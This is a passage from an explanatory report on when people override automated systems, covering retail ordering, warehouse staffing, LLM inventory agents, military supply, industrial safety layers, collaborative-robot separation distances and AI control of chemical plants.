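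Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to speed up the armed forces' adoption of drones and robots. The command is meant to bring operators and engineers together so that they can adapt weapons quickly, which Hegseth presented as the lesson of Ukraine (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal memo of 30 November sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo's mission statement mentions cheap, scalable unmanned systems and lasting combat power, but not how people will supervise these systems.

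## Logistics: field studies of people overriding algorithms

Field studies in logistics can measure what is gained or lost when a person overrides a system by rejecting or changing its recommendation. A retailer, unlike an army at war, can follow its buyers' wishes in some shops and ignore them in others, then compare the results.

### From sales data to an order

A typical ordering program calculates a target stock and orders whatever is missing. Suppose a shop sells an average of 100 units of a product a week, with a standard deviation of 20. It orders every week and waits a week for delivery, so its stock has to cover two weeks, in which it sells 200 units on average. The program adds a safety margin based on the critical fractile, which is

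profit per unit ÷ (profit per unit + cost of holding an unsold unit).

If the profit is $9 and the holding cost $1, the critical fractile is 0.9, so the shop should hold enough to meet demand 90% of the time. If sales follow a bell curve and each week is independent of the last, that means about 236 units. With 90 units on the shelf and 80 on the way, the program orders 66.

A manager can change the sales forecast, the size of the order or the day it goes out. A warehouse packer can use a different box from the one the program chose, and a driver can leave the route that a program calculated as the shortest. Using a larger box affects one parcel, while overriding a forecast can affect purchasing, production and deliveries.

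The program works only with the data it has. If the lorry carrying the 80 units has been stolen and nobody has updated the records, the program still orders 66. A manager who has heard about the theft would order 146.

### Car parts that buyers wanted to keep

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) tested overrides at an American retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes the experiment. A program used local car registrations, weather and sales histories to forecast demand in each store, and flagged products not worth their shelf space. The company's buyers overrode more than half of these flags and kept the products.

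In a 12-month trial covering more than 30,000 products, the retailer followed the buyers' overrides in some randomly selected stores and ignored them in others. Stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable. But for new products in growing markets, the overrides raised profit by more than 23%. The overall result was negative because most of the products were for mature or declining markets.

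New parts have little sales history for a program to learn from, but manufacturers know early on which ones are in demand. This is because while a car is under warranty, its dealer usually supplies the parts and orders them from the manufacturer. In interviews, the buyers said they often exchanged information with the manufacturers that supplied them.

Because the stores were chosen at random, the experiment is strong evidence that the overrides themselves lowered profit. It is less clear why new parts were an exception. Buyers may have known more about them, or the program may have judged them so badly that any cautious person would have done better. Either way, the retailer had reason to let buyers decide about new parts and to be stricter about overrides on old ones. Kesavan and Kushwaha suggested that buyers could choose which products to stock while the program distributed them among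 the stores.

The buyers also had little chance to learn from their mistakes. Stock in this retailer's industry turns over only about once a year, so an unwanted part can sit on the shelf for months before anyone can be sure it was a bad choice.

### Large and small changes to forecasts

Sales planners get feedback sooner, but they don't necessarily use it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. A program made each forecast, and planners could then change it. On average, their changes improved accuracy in three of the companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy.

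*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, shows that the direction of the change also mattered. Planners at three of the companies, all manufacturers, changed between 61% and 92% of forecasts, while those at the fourth, a retailer, changed 8% to 14%. When the retailer's planners made a small upward change, sales exceeded the program's forecast only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing the direction at random. Their large downward changes were in the right direction 82% of the time.

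To test a ban on small changes, which these findings seem to support, Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smallest half of the changes in forecasts they had set aside for testing. They also tried halving every change, and a statistical correction that used past results to reweight the program's forecast and the planners' change. The table gives the average error as a percentage of actual sales, with some extreme cases removed.

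| Planners' change | Program alone | With planners' changes | Smallest half cancelled | Every change halved | Statistical correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 32.3% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 38.1% | 32.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 52.6% | 29.8% | 36.0% | 49.3% | 28.6% |
| Retailer, upward | 30.3% | 47.7% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 27.4% |
| Retailer, downward | 35.2% | 23.6% | 27.0% | 27.8% | 18.9% |

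Cancelling small changes made the forecasts worse in three rows and hardly affected the fourth. Small downward changes were usually in the right direction, so cancelling them discarded useful information. The serious damage came from large upward changes that were wrong or excessive. Halving every change reduced this damage but also shrank the downward changes, which were already too small. The statistical correction was more accurate than the planners' forecasts in every row, although for the manufacturers' upward changes it was still no better than the program alone.

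Optimism and incentives are both likely reasons for the bad upward changes. The retailer's planners often entered the amount they wanted to stock instead of the amount they expected to sell, so some of their "errors" were stocking decisions entered as forecasts.

The exact percentages are probably out of date, because the data come from 2003 to 2005 and the programs were simple. The retailer's program predicted sales less accurately than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's. People have less to correct when the forecasts are better.

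### Reasons the program ignores

An override can look like a mistake because the program measures only part of what matters. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) analysed orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations in five shops of a supermarket chain. Managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quiet ones. The program did not, because it took no account of the work of unpacking goods and filling shelves, or of the extra sales from keeping shelves full.

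Van Donselaar and colleagues inferred these reasons from statistical patterns, such as how often managers moved products that arrive in large cases. They then used the managers' behaviour to design a correction to the automatic orders. The correction spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with about the same amount of stock. Once the program accounted for the problem the managers had found, they no longer needed to solve it by hand every day.

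Changing the timing of orders isn't always wise. Bauer Human-Centered AI Lab's *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022) also describes store managers who postponed orders the system had recommended and rushed to place others it had not, but links this to behavioural biases. The same behaviour can therefore come from useful knowledge in one company and bad habits in another, and a company has to measure the effect on stock, sales and workload to find out which.

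Van Mieghem and colleagues found that packers at Alibaba departed from the program's instructions for 5.8% of packages, for both good and bad reasons. Sometimes a packer had information that led to a better solution. In other cases the instructions were too awkward to follow, for instance because the items fitted the box in only one complicated arrangement. Packers who switched boxes chose a larger one about three-quarters of the time, and switching increased packing time by 50%, according to slides by the researcher Imdahl.

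The researchers trained a model to predict when packers would switch to larger boxes, and assigned larger boxes to those packages from the start rather than forbidding switches. In a randomised experiment, this lowered the switching rate among the targeted packages from 29.5% to 23.8% and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. Larger boxes can cost more, but Miller (2020), in *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making*, reports an estimated net benefit to Alibaba of more than $2.6 million a year. The model had not captured all the packers' reasons for switching, since they still switched some of the targeted packages to larger boxes.

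### Amazon's plan to enforce staffing advice

Amazon has considered being much less accommodating of overrides. IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (July 2026) relayed a Business Insider report, based on internal documents and messages, about software that assigns warehouse workers to tasks. Amazon planned to extend the software to dozens of North American sites and estimated that it could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year. But some managers ignored the software's advice or asked engineers to switch off the automatic controls.

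The managers complained that the software overreacted to brief dips in package volume and moved people away from urgent work. One said that its staffing changes left packages circulating around the building. Another asked whether it accounted for some workers being physically much better suited than others to catching up on a backlog. The documents also describe less defensible behaviour, such as overstaffing and changing time records to hide hours.

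BloombergQuint reports that in 2019 Amazon told managers at one warehouse to leave most decisions to an earlier program, AutoFlow, whose recommendations changed every 15 minutes. It too overreacted to modest changes at first. A former department head said that his team would have done better than the software, but the message was to let it fail and learn.

According to one of the 2026 documents, Amazon can't measure the software's accuracy unless managers follow its advice. This is partly right, because if managers change every bad recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened had they followed it. But if Amazon enforced the advice everywhere, it couldn't see what the managers would have achieved by overriding it. The car-parts retailer avoided both problems by ignoring overrides in a random selection of stores.

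Amazon disputes the report's main premise. It says that it is testing the software at a few American sites, that managers still make the final staffing decisions, and that the messages came from a few managers during an early pilot. Neither the documents nor the complaints include a measured comparison between the software and the managers, so they don't show which was better.

Overrides can also affect how fairly workers are evaluated. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (2025), a study of warehouse workers under algorithmic management, found that managers play a large role in resolving discrepancies in the data used to evaluate workers. A manager can find out, for example, that someone was slow because a machine had broken down. But this protection depends on the manager, and workers in the study found managers unpredictable. An override can correct an unfair score or introduce favouritism,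 and neither effect would necessarily be visible in profit figures.

### AI agents that place orders

Large language models can use information that ordinary ordering programs ignore, such as a product description or the time of year. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared these models with a standard formula on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, 600 of them based on real sales data. With Gemini 3 Flash, the average score was 0.445 for the formula alone, 0.494 for the language model alone and 0.538 for the model when it could see the formula's recommendation. The model was better at detecting sudden changes in demand, while the formula was better at tracking stock when deliveries took a long time.

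They then had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom. Each person managed three products, with a different division of work for each, in random order. The results, with the two automatic versions for comparison, were:

| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's advice | 0.466 |
| AI agent that saw the formula's advice | 0.482 |
| AI agent with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
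| Person who saw the AI agent's advice and reasoning | 0.534 |

People added most when they had the final say on every order. Giving the AI agent occasional general guidance worked no better than leaving it alone. For one product, the final say was useful because some deliveries never arrived but the formula still counted them as on the way, like the stolen lorry in the earlier example. The AI agent sometimes missed this and followed the formula, while many people noticed and ordered more.

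This differs from the usual laboratory result, in which people and AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. The difference may be partly because the people and the AI agent were about equally good and made partly different mistakes. Baek and colleagues estimate that, depending on the product, at least 30% to 60% of people did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. But when they examined the three products separately, the average benefit was clear for only one. Stronger models than those in the experiment are now available and may catch more of the lost deliveries themselves.

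Giving people the final say also takes much more of their time. At two minutes per order, reviewing 10,000 orders would take 333 hours a day, or about 42 eight-hour shifts. People managing three products in a classroom don't face this workload.

Tests in working companies can also exclude the cases where people matter most. *ORPR* (2025) describes a 30-day trial of an AI ordering model at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, in September 2025. JD.com's managers chose the products and favoured those with a high automation rate, meaning staff had usually carried out the program's decisions unchanged. This made the model's effect easier to isolate, but the trial is a poor guide to products that staff often override.

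### Making overrides more useful

These studies suggest that people should concentrate on cases in which they know something the system doesn't. One way to organise this is management by exception, in which the program handles ordinary decisions and passes a person the unusual ones, such as orders for new products, orders far above the normal size or overdue deliveries. If a company places 10,000 orders a day and the program passes on 2% of them, checking those 200 orders for ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, which five people can manage in a day.

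People may also make better judgments when they have fewer cases to review. At the fashion chain Zara, managers who set prices with a program's help were more likely to override its recommendations when they had too many to check, according to the business school IESE. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue from their decisions, and those who had overridden the program most began to follow it more.

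But thresholds work only for exceptions the program can detect. The order for 66 units looks normal even though the lorry is gone. Staff therefore also need a way to raise a case themselves.

Companies can also limit how far a person may change a recommendation. A 20% limit would prevent many overly optimistic forecasts, but it would also block a necessary doubling of the forecast after a competitor's factory burns down. The forecasting study's results support a more specific rule, such as requiring a second opinion on large upward changes and allowing more freedom for downward ones. Another company might need the reverse, so it should check its own records before setting a rule.

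A more selective approach is to block only overrides that are likely to turn out badly. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues studied this at Zalando, an online fashion retailer where algorithms set most prices and managers can override them. Their two experiments involved more than 700,000 products, and the first concerned overrides that a profit forecast predicted would perform poorly, according to the summary of *Human Machine Interaction in Pricing*. Because such a filter relies on a forecast based on past data, it may block a manager who is responding to something the data don't yet reflect.

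Recording the reason for each override would let a company tell good overrides from bad ones later. Three of the four companies in the forecasting study had software with space for notes, but planners used it irregularly and could not explain their old changes from what they had written. Fildes and colleagues recommend a standard list of reasons. With one, the company could see, for example, that changes based on a supplier's warning usually helped and those based on a hunch did not. Choosing a reason might take 15 seconds, which adds up to 50 minutes a day for 200 overrides. People might also learn to pick whichever reason attracts the fewest questions, so the company would still have to compare the reasons with the results.

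If mistakes do little harm, a company can also ignore a small random share of overrides. This would show how many of the program's errors people catch and how many good recommendations they reject, and the company needs both figures to calculate whether checking is worthwhile.

### Military supply

Armies also use software to decide what to repair, what to send and how to send it. Military staff override it much as people in business do, but war changes what they know and the consequences of their mistakes.

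Predictive maintenance uses readings such as vibration and oil temperature to estimate which parts will soon fail. In an illustrative fleet of 1,000 engines, 20 will fail next month. A program that flags 80% of the failing engines and 5% of the healthy ones will flag 16 that will fail and 49 that won't. With only 30 spare engines, the army can't replace all 65. A mechanic can inspect the flagged engines and may know that some of them have been flying through sand. Sensor readings can't determine whether a doubtful engine matters more in an ambulance helicopter or in one used for training, so an officer has to decide.

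An army could record what the program and the mechanic each recommended, then take apart the removed engines and look for damage. This would reveal unnecessary replacements. The army should not test a mechanic's warnings by randomly ignoring them, because that could endanger a crew.

Resupply programs face sharper changes in demand than shops do. If being one shell short is 99 times as bad as having one too many, the critical fractile formula requires enough stock to meet demand 99% of the time. With the shop's figures, this raises the target from 236 units to about 266. But a unit that fired 100 shells in each quiet week might need 1,000 during an attack, and no safety margin calculated from quiet weeks would cover that. Planners who know about the attack have the kind of information that makes an override valuable. They may also have good reason to keep that information out of a widely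 shared supply system, so changing the order by hand could be the only safe way to use it.

However, units that expect to receive less than they request have an incentive to exaggerate. Their figures would then mix what they expect to use with what they want to have in stock, as the retailer's forecasts did. If headquarters cut every request by the same percentage, it would hurt the honest units most.

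An enemy may try to corrupt the data a military supply program depends on, which supermarket customers rarely do. The enemy can send false reports of shortages or hide damage to a road. It can also watch deliveries, since a sudden stockpile of fuel may reveal where an attack will start. Sending every convoy by the shortest route saves time, but it also makes it easier for the enemy to predict where to place a bomb. A driver's detour that would count as waste in a civilian study may therefore be sensible in war, and an army may want its routing program to vary the routes on purpose.

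In a leader-follower convoy, soldiers drive the first lorry and uncrewed lorries follow it. If a convoy of five normally has two soldiers in each lorry, this keeps eight of them off the road, but it also leaves eight fewer people to notice an ambush or change a tyre. If a follower loses track of the leader and stops under fire, it could block the road for every vehicle behind. The commander's orders therefore have to cover lost contact, as with the robot vehicle that carried the unconscious soldier. For example, they could have the lorry pull over or continue to a meeting point.

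## Production: field evidence from plants and robots

A lorry that stops under fire can endanger a whole convoy, but most factory machines are safe once they stop. Plant designers therefore let machines shut down without human approval, but leave people to set the limits and decide when to restart.

### Three layers of control

In a chemical plant, for example, an automatic controller might hold a heated tank at 150°C by reading the temperature several times a second and adjusting a steam valve. Operators choose the target temperature, watch for trends and deal with faults such as a sticking valve. A separate safety system, with its own sensor and valve, cuts off the steam at 180°C with or without the operators' agreement.

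IEC 61511, the international standard for such safety systems in the process industries, rates them by how much they reduce risk. Suppose the controller lets the tank overheat once a year. If operators respond correctly to nine alarms in ten and the safety system works 99 times in 100, the tank will get dangerously hot about once in 1,000 years. This holds only if the layers fail independently. If the controller failed because its sensor was stuck at 150°C, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm won't sound and the interval drops to 100 years.

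The standard allows people to be part of the safety layer. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sets out the conditions in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. A plant may count an operator's response to an alarm as reducing the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to ten, provided it carries out extra documentation, training and testing for that alarm. If the plant claims a larger reduction, the whole chain from the sensor through the operator to the valve counts as a safety instrumented system, like the automatic cut-off on the tank.

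Operators often have too little time to respond to an alarm before the process becomes dangerous. *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from the Institution of Chemical Engineers' Safety Centre, gives ten minutes as the expected average time for an operator to assess an alarm, correct the problem and see the process recover. A plant can rely partly on an operator if a tank takes an hour to go from alarm to danger, but not if it takes two minutes.

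People usually control the restart even when the stop is automatic. In a robot cell at Siemens, for example, a beam of light guards the open side and stops the robot when anyone breaks it. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* that the robot then stays still until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed this on a screen, because the safety standards forbid an automatic restart.

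This works because an unnecessary stop only wastes production, while an unwanted start could crush somebody. Air defence has no equally safe default. The *Gravely* could have been lost if its gun had held fire, but such a gun could also shoot down an airliner.

### Alarm overload at Milford Haven

Operators can also be overwhelmed when they have hours to act. On 24 July 1994 a lightning storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A valve stuck shut while the control room's screens showed it as open, and about five hours after the storm an explosion injured 26 people. In the 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

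HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists among the causes an excessive number of alarms, screens that gave no overview of the process, poor maintenance and a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed. It also criticises attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. Fewer alarms might have helped the operators find the stuck valve, but an automatic shutdown would have helped even if they hadn't found it.

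Guidance on alarm rates follows from the ten minutes an operator needs. One alarm every ten minutes makes 144 a day. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) set the recommended rates beside much higher ones from industry:

| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Alarms standing at one time | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
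| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

Operators at the Milford Haven refinery faced 250 alarms in ten minutes. Peaks of that size were apparently still common seventeen years later, so the refinery's alarm system was ordinary, though conditions that day were very bad.

The recommended peak of ten alarms in ten minutes is ten times what an operator can fully deal with, so it is manageable only if most of the alarms are minor or have the same cause. The IChemE Safety Centre therefore also recommends that about 80% of alarms have low priority and only about 5% high priority, and that a plant exceed the peak less than 1% of the time. It suggests starting with the "bad actors", alarms that repeat often and needlessly, because removing a few can greatly reduce the load. These targets draw on a guide that EEMUA (2024), an association of industrial equipment users, has since revised.

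### How far a robot must stay from a person

A robot that works beside people has far less than ten minutes to avoid hitting one. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a rule for the distance at which the robot must start to stop. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, explain it as a sum:

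person's travel while the robot reacts and stops + robot's travel while it reacts + robot's stopping distance + margins.

The margins allow for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are, and for how far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. If nothing measures the person's speed, the rule uses 1.6 metres a second, a brisk walk.

Suppose a robot moves at 1 metre a second, takes 0.1 seconds to react, then needs 0.4 seconds and 0.2 metres to stop. The margins add up to 0.2 metres.

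- The person walks 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 metres.
- The robot travels 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- It travels another 0.2 metres while braking.
- The margins add 0.2 metres.

The required distance is 1.3 metres, and the person's own movement accounts for more than half of it. A faster robot needs more space because it travels farther and also because the person has longer to walk towards it. With equally hard braking, the distances are:

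| Robot speed | Time to stop after reacting | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres a second | 0.2 seconds | 0.78 metres |
| 1 metre a second | 0.4 seconds | 1.30 metres |
| 2 metres a second | 0.8 seconds | 2.64 metres |

Doubling a robot's speed from 1 to 2 metres a second doubles the distance people must keep from it, which quadruples the floor area they must stay out of. In a busy workshop, the faster robot might stop so often that it produces less than the slower one.

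The same calculation shows why nobody relies on a supervisor with a stop button as the main protection. Even a supervisor who never looked away might need one second to notice the danger and press the button, which would raise the reaction time from 0.1 to 1.1 seconds and the required distance from 1.3 to 3.9 metres.

The rule has recently become more binding. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the old and new editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. Part 2 of the 2025 edition covers separation in section 5.14.5 and puts the formulas in Annex L, which is mandatory for anyone claiming to meet the standard. The paper describes the 2016 specification as fully absorbed into the new standard, although ISO (2025) still presents it as a complement.

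The new edition also strengthens control in advance by requiring whoever installs the robot to document its stopping distances and response times, and to protect the safety settings against unauthorised changes. The settings still depend on assumptions, such as how fast people move. Someone running at 3 metres a second would cover 1.5 metres while the robot in the example reacted and stopped, so the safe distance would be 2 metres instead of 1.3.

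In other situations the assumptions are too cautious. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) argues that they cause unnecessary halts. It proposes that the robot keep predicting how close a person could get before the robot stops, so that it could keep moving when someone nearby is walking away.

Many robots also slow down before they have to stop. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes cells in which a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The robot stops if someone enters the inner field and runs at full speed if both are empty. If someone is only in the outer field, the robot's speed rises in proportion to their distance from the inner one. If the fields ended at 1.3 and 2.3 metres, the robot would run at half speed with a person 1.8 metres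 away. The system also records where people stand and uses this to propose better fields. Engineers can then correct a limit that somebody first had to guess, and Baum and Laux require control in advance to allow such corrections.

Himmelsbach and colleagues suggest using thermal cameras to avoid needless stops. Current sensors treat a driverless cart like a person, so the robot slows for both. The cameras detected people up to 4 metres away, which would let the robot work closer to carts than to people. But clothing, helmets and masks hide body heat, and mistaking a person for a cart would be much worse than stopping for a cart. A cautious design would allow the shorter distance only for objects it had positively identified as carts.

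### When stopping is dangerous

Cutting the power makes a robot arm or a wheeled cart safe, but it makes a walking humanoid robot fall over. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". Their robot, a Unitree G1, picks up and moves small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. When someone breaks a light beam, the safety system sends the robot a radio command to stop and stand still instead of cutting its power. The robot also stands still if it loses the radio link.

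The robot's safety therefore depends on the software that keeps it balanced when something has already gone wrong. Ding and colleagues could use established methods to assess everything up to the stop command, but not the robot's response to it. The onboard computer is not safety-rated, and no standard yet covers how a balancing robot should stop. Stopping mid-step is particularly hard because the robot is standing on one leg.

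The EU's Machinery Regulation lets a remote supervisor order driverless machinery to stop or to move to a safe position. Stopping may be unsafe for some machines, so their designers have to define a safe position in advance.

### AI in direct control

In most plants AI gives advice or predicts faults, but in a few it moves the valves. In early 2022 two Japanese companies, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical maker JSR, let an AI program control a distillation column for 35 days. Conventional automatic controllers had not worked on this part of the plant, so experienced operators had adjusted the valves by hand. The program learned by trial and error on a simulator before it controlled the real column. It had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product pure while using as much waste heat as possible, even as the weather changed the temperature.

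The companies reported that the products met their standards. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the program for regular use in 2023, after about a year of operation, and reported 40% lower steam use than under manual control. In 2025 Yokogawa and the oil company Aramco reported that several such programs were controlling part of a Saudi gas plant and had cut steam use there by 10–15%.

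The companies stand to gain from these figures, and a comparison with earlier manual operation is weaker evidence than a randomised trial such as Alibaba's. But a year includes both summer and winter, so the result is less likely to be luck. The arrangement also fits a plant's layers of control, because the AI replaced the operator's routine adjustments but not the emergency shutdown. The effect on operators is less clear. If they no longer adjust the valves, they may lose the skill they would need when the program fails, as Bainbridge warned in 1983.

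*Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (Kim, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed, AI-controlled robot that worked beside people in a South Korean factory. It inserted and soldered the cables of electric motors, a job that workers had done by hand. The robot made 108 motors in 5 hours and 10 minutes without a fence around it. Each motor took 159 seconds, not counting safety pauses and slowdowns, compared with 141 for an experienced worker. At that rate the 108 motors would have taken about 4 hours and 46 minutes, so the pauses and slowdowns added roughly 24 minutes.

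A neural network used a laser sensor to detect people. It stopped the robot if anything entered the work area, and cut its speed to 70% if something came within 0.3 to 0.6 metres of the table. Unlike the robot at Siemens, this one resumed by itself once the area was clear. Automatic restart can be safe if the sensor covers the whole area and reliably detects anyone still inside, whereas a light beam only detects people crossing it. Kim and colleagues report that the system allowed tighter safety zones, so the robot could adjust its speed efficiently as workers came and went. They call it a research prototype, not a certified safety system.

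The robot correctly inserted 322 of 324 cables (99.4%). Each motor has three cables, so at most two of the 108 motors (1.9%) needed repair. The robot had wrongly registered both faulty cables as fully inserted, but a worker found them during routine checks and fixed each in about 47 seconds. People were therefore most useful inspecting the finished work, when they had time to test each motor, rather than supervising every movement.

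The worker now loads parts every 12 to 15 minutes and tests finished motors in between. This nearly doubles the output of the soldering stage, but Kim and colleagues estimate that it raises the whole factory's production by only about 5%, because soldering is a small part of making a motor. The researchers all work for Neuromeka, which makes the robot and owns the factory. The five-hour run is also too short to reveal rare failures.

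### Factories and mines without people

Some companies avoid the separation problem by removing people from the production line. The Japanese robot maker Fanuc has run lines unattended for up to a month at a time since the early 2000s, and the Chinese company Xiaomi opened a phone factory in 2024 that it says can run around the clock without production workers. With nobody on the line, a fault mostly threatens products and equipment. Technicians are still at risk when they enter for repairs, so the important human decisions are when to stop the line, who may go in and when to restart it.

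Driverless trucks in open-pit mines work on the same principle over a much larger area. In May 2025 the Chinese energy company Huaneng put 100 electric ones into service at its Yimin coal mine in Inner Mongolia. It claimed they moved coal and rock 20% more efficiently than trucks with drivers.

The longest safety record comes from the mining company Rio Tinto, which said in 2018 that its driverless trucks in Australia had caused no injuries since it introduced them in 2008. This is encouraging, particularly as removing the driver means one fewer person at risk. But calculating an injury rate would require the hours or distance driven, and a fair comparison would also need the record of trucks with drivers on similar roads.

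Driverless and ordinary vehicles do sometimes collide. In 2014 a driverless truck at another company's mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a water cart with a driver in it. The truck detected the cart but could not stop in time to avoid a collision. The cart's driver had not known where the truck would turn. As with the robot arm, detection was not enough without sufficient distance. A display of the truck's planned route might have given the driver more control than a stop button.

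### Government guidance on AI in plants

In December 2025 cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and five other countries published joint advice on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as dams, power stations and water works. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), named here after the American agency that led the work with Australia's, is voluntary. It advises operators to:

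- limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop
- set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control
- log what the AI does separately from what people and other machines do
- send data out of the plant for AI to analyse, without giving the AI a permanent connection back in
- keep staff able to run the equipment by hand and to check the AI against other sensors.

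The agencies are firmer on safety. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can generate plausible but false information. They also write that "humans are responsible for functional safety".

The agencies' rule that people must make every safety decision is best understood as being about responsibility and design. A person decides that the steam must stop at 180°C and answers for that choice, and a simple, well-tested device carries it out. Taken literally, the rule would conflict with the heated tank's automatic shutdown, but the agencies add that people make the tools that keep a plant safe, and they count some conventional safety systems as a form of AI that plants have long used.

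The advice to keep a human in the loop is harder to reconcile with programs like Yokogawa's. No operator could properly review every small valve movement, and one who tried would soon approve them without looking. The agencies say to "limit" such programs rather than forbid them, and suggest requiring a person to intervene at certain points, such as when a reading crosses a threshold or two sensors disagree. The program could then move a valve between 40% and 60% open on its own, but would need approval to go outside that range. This would preserve most of the program's speed, but someone would have to check that no combination of permitted movements is dangerous.

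Adding AI can also overload operators with alarms, as happened at Milford Haven. The agencies warn that false alarms from AI can distract operators and cause further mistakes. If a program checked 10,000 readings a day and raised a false alarm for 0.5% of them, it would add 50 alarms a day, about a third of the 144 that one operator can handle daily. The agencies therefore want plants to compare the number of false alarms with the number of real faults.

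AI models have improved much since the guidance appeared, so its concern about invented information may matter less in future. Certification is a more lasting obstacle. Ding and colleagues cite a conventional emergency stop whose sensing and decision-making parts together have fewer than six dangerous failures per billion hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 500 million hours without a failure, or 1,000 identical systems running for 58 years. Engineers avoid this by calculating the rate from the known failure rates of simple parts. They have no comparable method for a neural network, whose mistakes come from what it has learned and not from parts wearing out. Until they have one, operators can let AI run the process inside the limits, but they have good reason to leave the emergency stop to a device simple enough that engineers can calculate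 its failure rate.
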